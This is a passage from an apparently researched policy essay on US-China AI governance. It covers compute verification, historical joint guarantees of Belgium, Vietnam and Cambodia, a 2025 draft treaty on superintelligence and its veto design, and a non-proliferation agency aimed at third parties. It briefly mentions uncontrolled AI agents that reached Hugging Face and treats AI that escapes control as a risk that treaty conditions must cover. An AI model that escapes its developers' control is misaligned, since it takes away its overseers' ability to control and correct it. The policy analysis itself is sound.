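- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust.

Amodo sells hardware for this kind of research, so it has a reason to sound optimistic. A rack is also far smaller than Colossus 2. In 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that the American government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre. The estimates by Harack and colleagues assume serious effort, and more than a year after their publication no government had announced a programme on that scale.

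| Check | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Numbers and locations | Could start immediately |
| Satellites and outside power estimates | Size and location of large sites | In use |
| Data-centre inspections | Equipment, layout and security | Could start now, but not continuous |
| Power sensors inside sites | Broad type of computing | Under test |
| Separate devices on networks or beside chips | The answer to an agreed question, if they work | Several months to two years of focused work; small pilots in 2026 |
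| New features inside chips | Same as above | Several years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

Several weak checks can replace one intrusive check. In the invented example, inspectors needed a 60% chance of catching a cheat. Two independent checks that each have a 40% chance would together have a 64% chance, because a cheat would escape both 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of this kind.

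The layers help only if they cover the chips a cheat would use. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect system that covers 80% of a country's hardware and ask how worried its rival should be about the other 20%. If smugglers supplied about a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI estimates, a perfect system that covered only the other chips would miss that third, a larger gap than the 20% in the example. American negotiators would probably care more about finding those chips than about better devices for the declared ones.

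### Whose inspectors?

A neutral agency could in theory avoid the trade-off if its staff saw the secrets and told each government only whether the other had complied. Coe and Vaynman note that both governments would have to trust the staff to report violations and to keep out spies. Iraq is a discouraging precedent, because the CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams there.

Each government would probably trust its own people most for evidence about the other country. Washington has experience with direct inspections under New START, and its worries about Chinese espionage would extend to Chinese nationals on an agency's staff. It would give little weight to an agency finding that contradicted American intelligence, as the dispute over Lop Nur suggests.

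Beijing would probably prefer visits to its sites by agency staff rather than American officers. It has accepted international chemical inspectors for decades, and it says the UN is the proper place to govern AI. A visit to Horinger by American officers would be much harder to defend at home. But China would want to vet the agency's staff, and it would have good reason to keep them out of military sites.

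Scher and colleagues try to meet both preferences by having their joint body support separate American and Chinese verification efforts. They acknowledge the checks could still leak sensitive information. With shared devices, agency staff could handle the routine visits while each government examined the equipment and received the results directly. The United States would then need to trust the staff less, and China could admit fewer Americans.

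Neither country has an obvious organisation to do its part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American government's new evaluation process as voluntary and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead it. In China, at least eight ministries and other bodies have a stake, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

### What if better algorithms need fewer chips?

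Chip counts become less useful to inspectors as algorithms improve. If the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability fell by two thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that needs 9,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years. A register that covered only the largest clusters would eventually miss the cluster used to train it.

Baker and colleagues reply that frontier development still takes thousands of chips, even after DeepSeek and others released efficient reasoning models. Developers tend to use better algorithms to build stronger models rather than to shrink their clusters. This is a good answer if the aim is to stop either country from racing ahead, but a weaker one if the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model would keep falling.

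Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to train across many small sites. They still think verification can work, but it would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, which would require more visits and more devices.

Scher and colleagues would let the two powers adjust the limits on training over time and would restrict research into better algorithms. Such research needs few chips, so they would enforce the restriction partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then ask about training methods, which are among companies' most closely guarded secrets. Better algorithms could therefore make a deal need more inspection while making each inspection harder to accept. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to start early, because they expect robust monitoring to become harder the longer governments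 wait.

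## Could the two powers guarantee one agency together?

The United States and China could probably guarantee an agency together if each kept a veto over penalties against itself. Such an agency could inspect and report, but it could not make either sponsor stop a violation. A stricter agency would be easy to design, but a sponsor that lost an important vote might leave, and nobody could make it stay.

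Joint guarantors promise together to uphold an arrangement and to act against anyone who breaks it. Rival powers have done this before, usually for a small country that each wanted to stop the other from controlling.

### Belgium: five guarantors and no procedure

In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed Belgium. Article 7 of the settlement, reproduced in *Treaty of London, 1839*, made Belgium "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State". The powers set up no commission or court to decide whether one of them had broken the promise. It was also unclear whether one guarantor had to act if the others did nothing. *A Popular History of The Great War* describes the guarantee as collective and says that the British government asked its lawyers in 1870 what Britain's individual obligations to Belgium were.

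The question was urgent because two of the guarantors, France and Prussia, had just gone to war with each other. In a House of Lords debate that August, recorded in Hansard, a speaker mentioned fears that the pressure of events would make one or both of them forget the promise. Britain responded by signing matching treaties with each. Under the first, printed in The London Gazette, Britain would help Prussia defend Belgium if French armies entered it. The *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French*, also printed there, contains the same promise to France against Prussia and its German allies. Britain would not fight outside Belgium, and the treaties would lapse a year after the war ended.

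Both armies stayed out of Belgium. The treaties probably helped, since an invader would have had to fight Britain as well. But neither army badly needed to cross Belgium.

Germany's war plan in 1914 required marching through Belgium, whose neutrality Prussia had promised by treaty to guarantee. Germany had inherited that promise but invaded on 4 August, and Britain, another guarantor, declared war the same day. The British cabinet had concluded a few days earlier that the treaty did not oblige Britain to fight, and many historians think fear of a Europe dominated by Germany mattered more in its decision. Austria, also a guarantor, sided with Germany.

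The 1839 guarantee of Belgian neutrality did limit the guarantors, because it barred their armies from Belgium, but it didn't limit the size of those armies. It held for 75 years, until Germany, one of the guarantors, invaded Belgium in 1914 because its war plan against France required it.

Britain's method in 1870 would be hard to apply to AI. It worked because Britain was a third power strong enough to tip the balance against whichever side cheated. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could in theory threaten to cut off either sponsor, but it is hard to imagine a Dutch government doing that to Washington.

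### Vietnam: a commission that could only report

The Geneva agreements of 1954 ended France's war in Indochina and divided Vietnam, supposedly for two years. They barred both halves from joining military alliances and from bringing in extra troops or weapons. Officers from neutral India, Western-aligned Canada and communist Poland formed a commission to check compliance.

The commission decided most questions by majority, but needed all three votes on violations that might restart the war. When its members disagreed, they sent separate reports to the countries that had attended the conference. Those countries had promised only to consult one another, in a declaration that nobody signed. The United States refused to join the declaration and said only that it would not use force to upset the agreements.

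Britain and the Soviet Union, which had chaired the conference together, were supposed to act on the commission's reports. In 1956 they let the deadline for a nationwide election pass and asked both halves of Vietnam to keep the truce. In June 1962 the Indian and Canadian members found, over Poland's dissent, that North Vietnam was sending men and arms into the South and that South Vietnam was taking far more American military aid than the agreements allowed. The two chairmen did nothing effective about either finding. The commission had no power to stop the war, but it stayed on through most of it, until 1973.

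The commission had established the facts reasonably well, but the governments that could have acted on them were backing opposite sides. As with Belgium, the restrictions covered what outside powers did in another country and did not limit those powers' own forces.

### Cambodia: a tie-breaker for everyone except the guarantors

In October 1991 Cambodia's four warring factions signed a peace agreement in Paris with 18 foreign governments, including the United States, China and the other three permanent members of the UN Security Council. The foreign governments promised to respect Cambodia's neutrality, to stop arming the factions, and to consult one another about violations. The UN spent more than $1.6 billion and sent about 22,000 people to disarm the factions, supervise the main ministries and hold an election.

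This agreement included a procedure for breaking deadlocks. A council of the factions advised the UN mission. If the factions could not agree, their chairman, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, decided. If he could not, the mission's head, Yasushi Akashi, decided. Akashi also judged whether the council's advice was consistent with the agreement.

The Khmer Rouge, the faction that had ruled during the genocide of the 1970s, refused to disarm in 1992 and kept UN staff out of its territory. China had been its main foreign backer, but that November it abstained and let the Security Council pass a resolution to cut off the group's fuel. The UN held the election without the Khmer Rouge in May 1993, and about 90% of registered voters took part. The guarantors were less firm in 1997, when Hun Sen, whose party had lost the election and then forced its way into a coalition, overthrew his fellow prime minister.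 Some donors suspended aid, but no government tried to reverse the coup.

Cambodia is the most encouraging of the three cases because the guarantors kept cooperating after a faction defected. Cooperation was easy for them because the Cold War was over and China gave up little by letting the Khmer Rouge fail. An AI agency would have to judge Chinese and American domestic policy, whereas Akashi's casting vote applied only to Cambodian factions.

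### The draft by Scher and colleagues

The most detailed design for a joint AI guarantee is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. The draft creates two bodies:

- An Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China as its only members. It sets policy and the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites, and appoints a director-general for four years, renewable once.
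- A Coalition Technical Body under the director-general, which tracks chips, monitors training and proposes changes to the technical rules.

The draft requires approval for training runs starting at 10²² FLOP and bans them at 10²⁴. For runs between those thresholds, a developer must hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who must be present at the site. Models trained before the agreement could stay in use, even those above the limit, but developers could not train them for more than another 10²³ FLOP.

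Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. This rule supports the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take around a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so at that speed they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared facilities and list them.

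The council makes all its own decisions by consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The director-general can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the council approves it. The technical body must give both powers everything it learns, unfiltered, for their separate verification efforts.

These vetoes can either block training or shield it from inspection. A medium-sized run cannot begin without both inspectors, so a Chinese refusal stops an American developer. But the United States can also protect that developer by refusing, because inspecting a suspected site requires both governments to agree. The draft is therefore much stricter about training that a sponsor declares than about training that it hides.

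Scher and colleagues say the political will was missing because in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger. For the meantime, they sketch a path that starts with joint declarations and a secure line between officials. Later, each side would warn the other before major training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would be an early step on that path.

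### An oversized run at Colossus 2

Suppose inspectors report that Colossus 2 has run a training job of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, and China complains. Under the draft, Washington has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. That may be too slow, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 40% of its top speed would finish the job in about 21 hours. The council could easily end up arguing over a completed model.

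The draft gives each power a veto, even when that power is the one accused. If accused, Washington could refuse a further inspection and block any finding against itself. The council could not then order tighter monitoring, demand the surrender of chips or call for sanctions.

China would still have some options. It would hold all the evidence, and its inspectors could refuse to approve any medium-sized American training run until Washington gave way. The draft also lets a member act alone on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, normally after trying measures such as sanctions. That member could sabotage the data centre with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, destroy it. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but China could veto a finding that it had gone too far. A veto that blocks milder penalties therefore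 makes such attacks more tempting.

Baruch demanded in 1946 that no country have a veto over the enforcement of atomic energy rules. Without a veto, a council of two would tie whenever its members disagreed, and someone else would have to decide. If the accused member lost its vote, the United States and China would each be the sole judge of the other, and could use that power to hobble a competitor.

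The director-general could break the tie, as Akashi could in Cambodia. Neither sponsor could dismiss this official alone, which gives some independence, but either could block a second term. Alternatively, the council could add members, and Washington and Beijing would then argue over each candidate's likely vote. If the director-general or the enlarged council ordered Washington to give up some of its chips, the US government would have to comply, ignore the ruling or leave the agency.

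If penalties were automatic, nobody would vote on them. Scher and colleagues mention one way to do this, but leave it out of the draft. Chips would need regular approval from several governments to keep working. If the approvals for Colossus 2 lapsed whenever a run passed 10²⁴ FLOP, Washington would need Beijing's consent to restart the site, and could no longer protect it by refusing to agree to a penalty.

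False alarms would be a serious problem. If monitors check 1,000 runs a year, of which one is illegal, and wrongly flag 1% of the legal ones, they will raise about ten false alarms for every real one. An automatic penalty would therefore have to be mild, perhaps a pause of a few days while inspectors investigate. Each government would also worry that during a crisis over Taiwan, when it most needed its data centres, its rival might withhold approval.

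### Deadlock or departure?

Some invented numbers show how much the risk of departure matters. Suppose an agency with a mutual veto prevents 60% of dangerous training, mainly because each side can see what the other is doing, and lasts for ten years. That is worth as much as six years of complete prevention. An agency without a veto prevents 90% for as long as it exists, but each year there is a chance x that a sponsor loses a vote and leaves, which ends the agency. Over ten years it is worth

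0.9 × [1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + … + (1 − x)⁹]

If x is 30%, this comes to only 2.9. The stricter agency is better than the one with a veto only when x is below about 9%.

A veto can also drive a member out, since China might leave after Washington blocks a finding. If the chance of such an exit is 5% each year, the agency with a veto is worth 4.8, and the stricter agency is better as long as x stays below about 15%.

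The chance x depends on how often a sponsor loses and how likely each loss is to make it leave. If a sponsor loses one vote every five years and has a 30% chance of leaving each time, x is 6%, which is low enough to justify doing without a veto. Disputes over paperwork or a late chip register might be like this. But if the agency ordered Washington to delete its best model, the chance of it leaving might be close to 100%.

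It makes sense to have different voting rules for different decisions. The sponsors could keep their vetoes over penalties but give them up over inspections and publishing findings. The Chemical Weapons Convention does roughly this. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the convention's, but theirs go ahead only if everyone on the council agrees.

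A sponsor without a veto over inspections could still refuse to let inspectors in, as American law allows the president to do with chemical inspections. But it would have to refuse openly, and its rival would learn something from the refusal. The Vietnam commission's experience suggests that publishing the facts may achieve little. Its findings, though, went to governments that had already taken sides, while the American and Chinese governments would be reading about a danger to themselves.

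### Who would pay?

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only council members pay for the regular budget, and the council sets their shares. Because it decides by consensus, each sponsor could veto its own share. The table shows three ways to divide a hypothetical budget of $500 million a year.

| Formula | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $250 million | $250 million |
| In proportion to UN dues | $262 million | $238 million |
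| In proportion to AI compute since 2022 | $439 million | $61 million |

Equal shares are the simplest option and suit a council where the two countries have equal votes. Splitting the cost in proportion to UN dues would give almost the same result, and both governments already accept those dues as the basis for what they pay toward nuclear inspections. Charging by compute would make the heaviest user pay the most, but Washington would question paying seven times as much as Beijing for the same vote. Beijing might dislike it even more, because an agency that relied on one country for 88% of its money would find it hard to rule against that country.

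Under any of these formulas, the agency would lose about half its income or more if the United States stopped paying. A fee on chips would spread the burden. If monitored facilities held 20 million H100-equivalents (another invented figure), an annual charge of $25 each, less than 0.1% of the chip's price, would raise the full $500 million. Companies would pay the agency directly. A government could still forbid them to, but that would take a deliberate step, whereas it can fall behind on its own dues by doing nothing.

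### How a sponsor could leave

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with harsh terms for leaving. It has no end date, and a state must give 12 months' notice to withdraw. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, the other members may still attack any superintelligence project it starts. But a government angry enough to leave would be very unlikely to surrender large clusters such as Colossus 2 or Horinger first. It would more likely skip the formal procedure, and the other side would lose its year of warning.

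Finke would let signatories withdraw on four months' notice, but only in extraordinary circumstances. He has in mind a non-signatory that obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The signatories would then need time to stay ahead of it. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would not recommend a right to withdraw.

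His reasoning applies less well to the two sponsors, because their data centres already exist. The United States could begin a forbidden run on the day its notice expired and finish it within a week. Four months' notice might give China enough time to prepare a response, but only if inspectors stayed at the American sites until the last day.

Older treaties offer little guidance. Finke surveys agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none lists specific conditions that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a state may leave before the treaty's purpose is achieved, with notice ranging from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although that treaty had no end date. It has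 also given notice under the Paris climate agreement twice, and it had not lost a ruling in either case.

An AI agreement needs better rules for ending because its sponsors would hope to lift the limits one day. Finke uses the term "relaxation conditions" for the tests for raising the ceiling on training, and looks for conditions that track the danger, that both sides can check, and that leave governments some freedom. No candidate does well on all three. A fixed date is easy to check but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safer. A run of years without accidents can also be checked, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the danger best, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough.

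He therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

This again reverses the effect of a veto. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either sponsor can keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to change them, whereas under Finke's plan either can end them after five years by refusing to extend them. Washington and Beijing would both probably find his version easier to sign, and a sponsor that lost a vote in the fourth year might wait for the limits to expire instead of withdrawing. But everyone would know the expiry date, and Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse could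 spend the time preparing, so OpenAI and DeepSeek might both be ready to start their largest training runs as soon as the agreement ends.

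## Would they sponsor an agency aimed mainly at others?

If the United States and China sponsor anything stronger than a hotline, it will probably be an agency aimed mainly at third parties. Both governments say they want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, and such an agency could do this without limiting what either country trains. But a criminal in a third country would most likely use an American or Chinese model, so even this agency would have to restrict the sponsors' own companies.

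### The threats both governments name

During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the planned AI protocol was meant "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public because hackers could exploit it. Bessent also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "then roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Beijing is unlikely to see itself as a recipient of American rules.

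He gave a longer list after the September talks, saying they had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyberattacks or biological threats (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The first item partly concerns the sponsors themselves, since the agents that reached Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's.

Chinese experts have said similar things. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls misuse by non-state actors "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". She suggests starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse, perhaps with a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber operations. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, goes further in an essay in *AI risks from non-state actors*. Zheng wants the two countries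 to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors and to leave each other's AI development alone.

Neither expert speaks for the Chinese government, and Xiao notes that Beijing has not published a clear agenda for the talks. But the experts' position fits the earlier payoff comparison, in which a sponsor that values its own freedom more than its rival's restraint prefers to limit only third parties. It also resembles the superpowers' collusion over nuclear weapons. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in November to start a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

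### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test exposed a gap in the NPT, because India had never joined and exporters were competing to sell nuclear equipment on easy terms. The following year, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their rules in 1978.

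Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree to export listed nuclear materials and equipment only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on them. In 1992, after inspectors found how much Iraq had bought from foreign companies, the group added goods that also have civilian uses, such as precision machine tools, and began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. It has no treaty, inspectors or penalties, and it decides by consensus.

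The rules made it harder to buy a complete plant for producing bomb material. France cancelled the sale of such plants to South Korea and Pakistan in the 1970s, although heavy American pressure probably mattered more than the group. Pakistan then bought individual parts, many from European companies, and built its own enrichment plant. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had built a network to buy these parts, and it later sold nuclear equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

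The sponsors also made exceptions for their friends. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had been created in response to India's nuclear test, to exempt India from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. China built additional reactors in Pakistan, which several members thought the rules forbade. The two countries could be expected to treat the rules of an AI suppliers' group the same way when Washington wanted to arm an ally with a strong model or Beijing wanted to keep a customer.

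### Resolution 1540

The exposure of Khan's network helped persuade the UN Security Council to adopt Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004. The resolution requires every state to ban non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports. A committee reads their reports and matches governments that need help with those that offer it.

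Nearly all UN members have sent the committee at least one report, and many have passed new laws. Poorer states often have large gaps in enforcement because they lack the customs officers, laboratories and prosecutors. The committee cannot inspect anyone or punish a state that does little. Nobody knows how many attacks the resolution has prevented, but the great powers still support it. They extended the committee's mandate by ten years in November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

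Each precedent would suit one sponsor better. A suppliers' group without staff or a treaty could probably survive Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI. China wants the UN at the centre and would be more comfortable with a Security Council resolution, which it could also veto.

### What an AI version would do

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, pairs its threat of sabotage between great powers with a non-proliferation plan aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. It argues that rivals can cooperate on this because none of them wants terrorists to have weapons of mass destruction. Under the plan, governments would track advanced chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, and companies would protect their models' parameters from theft. Companies would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and give sensitive biological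 help only to customers whose identity and purpose they had checked.

Chan adds shared safety guidelines and warnings about particular attackers. Without common rules, a criminal can simply look for the least restrictive model in either country, which he calls "safety arbitrage". Putting these proposals together gives an agency with five tasks:

| Task | What members would do | Who would bear most of it |
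|---|---|---|
| Secure model parameters | Meet a common standard against theft | American and Chinese developers |
| Screen customers | Check who wants help with biology or hacking | The same developers, and cloud companies |
| Track chips | Record sales and report missing chips | Chipmakers, resellers and buyers everywhere |
| Share warnings | Tell each other about attempted misuse | Developers and intelligence services |
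| Help weaker states | Pay for training, laws and testing | The sponsors |

If Anthropic closes the account of someone who asked Claude for help making a nerve agent, that person could turn to Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba could look for the same pattern of requests if Anthropic had shared a description of it. Chan suggests that governments and industry groups could share examples of such requests, along with the likely aims and identities of the people behind them. He notes that the United States and China have cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

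The United States and China would have trouble agreeing on what counts as misuse. Brown reports that China's spy chief warned in September of AI-driven "cognitive" warfare that could threaten political and ideological stability. Beijing might therefore want to be warned about a dissident who uses a chatbot to write leaflets, but Washington could not supply the dissident's name. A list of misuses limited to weapons and attacks on infrastructure would avoid much of this problem.

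The agency would need few inspectors in American or Chinese data centres, but three of its five tasks would fall largely on companies in the sponsoring countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also restricted its members' own exporters, but those exporters sold equipment that governments already licensed, whereas AI developers sell to the public and some give their most important product away.

### Open-weight models are a sponsor's own exports

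Developers cannot screen who uses an open-weight model, since anyone can run it on private hardware and train it to stop refusing requests. Brown reports that Bessent, on The Axios Show, described some Chinese models as "80%, 90% as powerful, without guardrails that can be imported anywhere in the world". His percentages are a rough political judgement. A more useful measure here is Epoch AI's estimate that open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026.

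With open models an average of four months behind closed ones, screening customers can do little more than delay the danger. Suppose that in January a closed American model becomes able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and its developer gives that help only to known biologists. By May, an open model with similar abilities might be available to everyone. Four months would give software companies time to fix security holes that the model could exploit, but it is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Open models could take longer than average to catch up in biology, because their developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data.

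*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that developers should not publish the weights of a model that could help cause mass casualties. Such a rule would affect China most, because its companies publish many of the strongest open models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many different models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, according to Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. They handle about two thirds of OpenRouter's traffic from developing countries. These figures overstate Chinese models' share of all AI use, because most people who use ChatGPT or Claude never go through OpenRouter. The figures still show that Beijing would be restricting one of its most successful technology exports.

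Invented numbers can illustrate how this affects the deal. In the earlier comparison, an agency limiting only third parties was worth 4 to each sponsor, which is 5 for the limits minus 1 for running costs. If China lost 5 from a ban on publishing strong models, the agency would be worth −1 to China and it would refuse. A narrower rule might cover only models that fail an agreed test for biological or cyber danger. If China lost only 1 from this rule and the limits were still worth 3 to each sponsor, China would gain 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Washington would gain 3 − 1 = 2 if American companies lost nothing, which is less than 4 but better than no agreement.

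The narrower rule would need someone to test a DeepSeek model before its release. If DeepSeek tested its own model, Washington would doubt the result. If a foreign evaluator tested it, China would be accepting a check on its own industry, and so would the United States once American companies published models above the same threshold.

Bessent thinks Beijing is becoming more worried. He said in the Axios interview that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", and cited a case in which Moonshot's Kimi model sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, and it supports his own proposals. But China plainly has an interest in stopping criminals from using Chinese models against Chinese banks.

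Open models also help defenders. Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the July incident at Hugging Face. The American position on open models is also inconsistent. Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told Congress in September that the administration wanted more of them, because large laboratories might otherwise capture their regulators. A strict ban on open models would therefore contradict the stated policy of both sponsors.

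### The quarrel over copying

The same month, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that the companies made millions of requests through resellers that hid where the requests came from, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

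China disputes the American case. Xiao recounts that its commerce ministry answered Bessent's talk of sanctions by accusing Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The American agencies acknowledge that distillation is a standard technique. The dispute is about whether Chinese companies evaded restrictions on access and broke the terms of use, and how much distillation contributed to their models. Readers have to take much of the public advisory on trust.

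This matters for the agency because a system that stops a terrorist from hiding behind a reseller would also stop a Moonshot engineer. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the advisory recommends stronger identity checks and monitoring for unusual patterns of use. Beijing would suspect, with some evidence, that Washington wanted customer screening mainly to prevent distillation. Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reports that American officials planned to raise distillation in the talks on AI safety, alongside cyberattacks.

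The agency could try to separate the two by screening only requests about dangerous biology and hacking. It would then not screen requests from an engineer who wanted to copy a model's skill at mathematics, and American companies would have to stop him without its help.

### The states that would have to comply

Other governments would have good reason to object. An agency run by Washington and Beijing might forbid Mistral, a French company, from publishing a model, even though France had no vote on the rule. Several governments made a similar complaint about Resolution 1540 in 2004, arguing that the 15 members of the Security Council should not write laws for the whole world.

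The June order that took two Anthropic models offline shows the risk of depending on a sponsor. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted by Rasser, that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. A hospital in Brazil that relied on either model would have lost it with no explanation and nobody to appeal to. Under a joint agency, the order might come from two governments instead of one, but the hospital would be no better off.

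Poorer states also worry about falling further behind. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, warns that rules focused on restriction could widen technology gaps and raise barriers for countries that develop late. Many of these countries are especially exposed to AI-enabled crime and lack the means to fight it. Qi wants technical help and shared practices, with restrictions only on clearly dangerous uses. This is roughly the bargain in the NPT, which promised peaceful nuclear technology to members without nuclear weapons. For AI, the sponsors might offer cheap access to tested models and pay for local cybersecurity teams.

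The United States and China have also weakened their case for asking others to legislate. Chen reports that at a G20 meeting around the start of September, both signed the Carolina Principles, which are meant to discourage AI-specific regulation. If they asked an Indonesian minister six months later to require customer screening, the minister could cite that agreement as a reason to refuse.

Two sponsors of an AI agency cannot ignore such objections as easily as they could in nuclear matters. Very few countries could make reactor parts in 1975, so an agreement among sellers covered most of the trade. But a copy of an open AI model can run on rented chips in almost any country. Zheng therefore calls cooperation between the two powers necessary but far from sufficient, and wants it to lead to a wider arrangement through the UN.

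### Disease or missiles?

Yang objects to the nuclear comparison. Nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states, sit in known places and are controlled through a chain of command, so a hotline between two capitals suits them well. He thinks most AI risk is different because capability spreads through developers and companies in many countries. He would treat it more like a pathogen. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* makes the related point that arms control mainly addresses threats between states, while AI also brings threats from non-state actors and from systems that do not do what their makers intended.

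If AI risk behaves like disease, the agency needs other countries to watch for incidents and report them. A strange attack on a power company might appear first in Vietnam, and a prompt report would let everyone else prepare. Qi also cites public health, where laboratories, companies and governments share early warnings. Such a system works only if countries are not punished for reporting. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and dozens of countries, including the United States, responded with travel bans on southern Africa. A government that expected to lose its access to chips after reporting an AI incident would be tempted to keep quiet.

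The comparison is limited because a new virus can emerge in any farm or forest, while frontier models still come from a few large data centres, so governments can act at the source much more easily with AI. They lose that advantage when a developer publishes the weights. A sensible agency would borrow from both fields, with controls on release in the two leading countries and open reporting everywhere else.

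### Could it later cover its sponsors?

Qi gives the best reason to think that an agency aimed mainly at others might later constrain its sponsors too. He argues that rivals should begin with small, separate projects, because repeated practice builds working trust that ambitious agreements cannot create at the start. An agency that had tested French and Indian models for five years would have experienced staff and accepted methods, and could run the same tests on a model from OpenAI. Its incident reports might also change the sponsors' minds. If most serious accidents turned out to start in American and Chinese laboratories, each government would have more reason to want limits on the other.

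Limits on both countries have some political support. Chris McGuire, the former American official, has proposed that the dialogue aim for limits on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Chen reports that a blog linked to Chinese state media insisted before the September talks that any limits on frontier AI apply equally to both countries' models. Beijing may have meant this as a defence against one-sided American demands, but it would be hard to disown if Washington offered equal limits.

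The Brookings article argues that McGuire's goal treats a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. It says even a more modest goal, agreed red lines for cyber operations and other dangers, is too much to expect in the next phase.

The nuclear record also suggests that the rules would not later extend to the sponsors. Nuclear rules tightened after 1974, but mostly for countries without nuclear weapons. The suppliers demanded fuller safeguards from their customers in 1992, and the IAEA gained stronger inspection powers in 1997, while American and Soviet warheads stayed outside the system.

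Trump and Xi have both recently objected to an outside body that might reach their own officials. In a joint statement with Putin in November, they criticised the International Criminal Court and insisted that state officials should be immune from its prosecutions, according to Okaz. Bessent also made what sounds like a non-proliferation argument for keeping American laboratories unrestricted. He said after the Shenzhen summit that their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. On that view, American companies should go faster if the spread of models becomes more dangerous.

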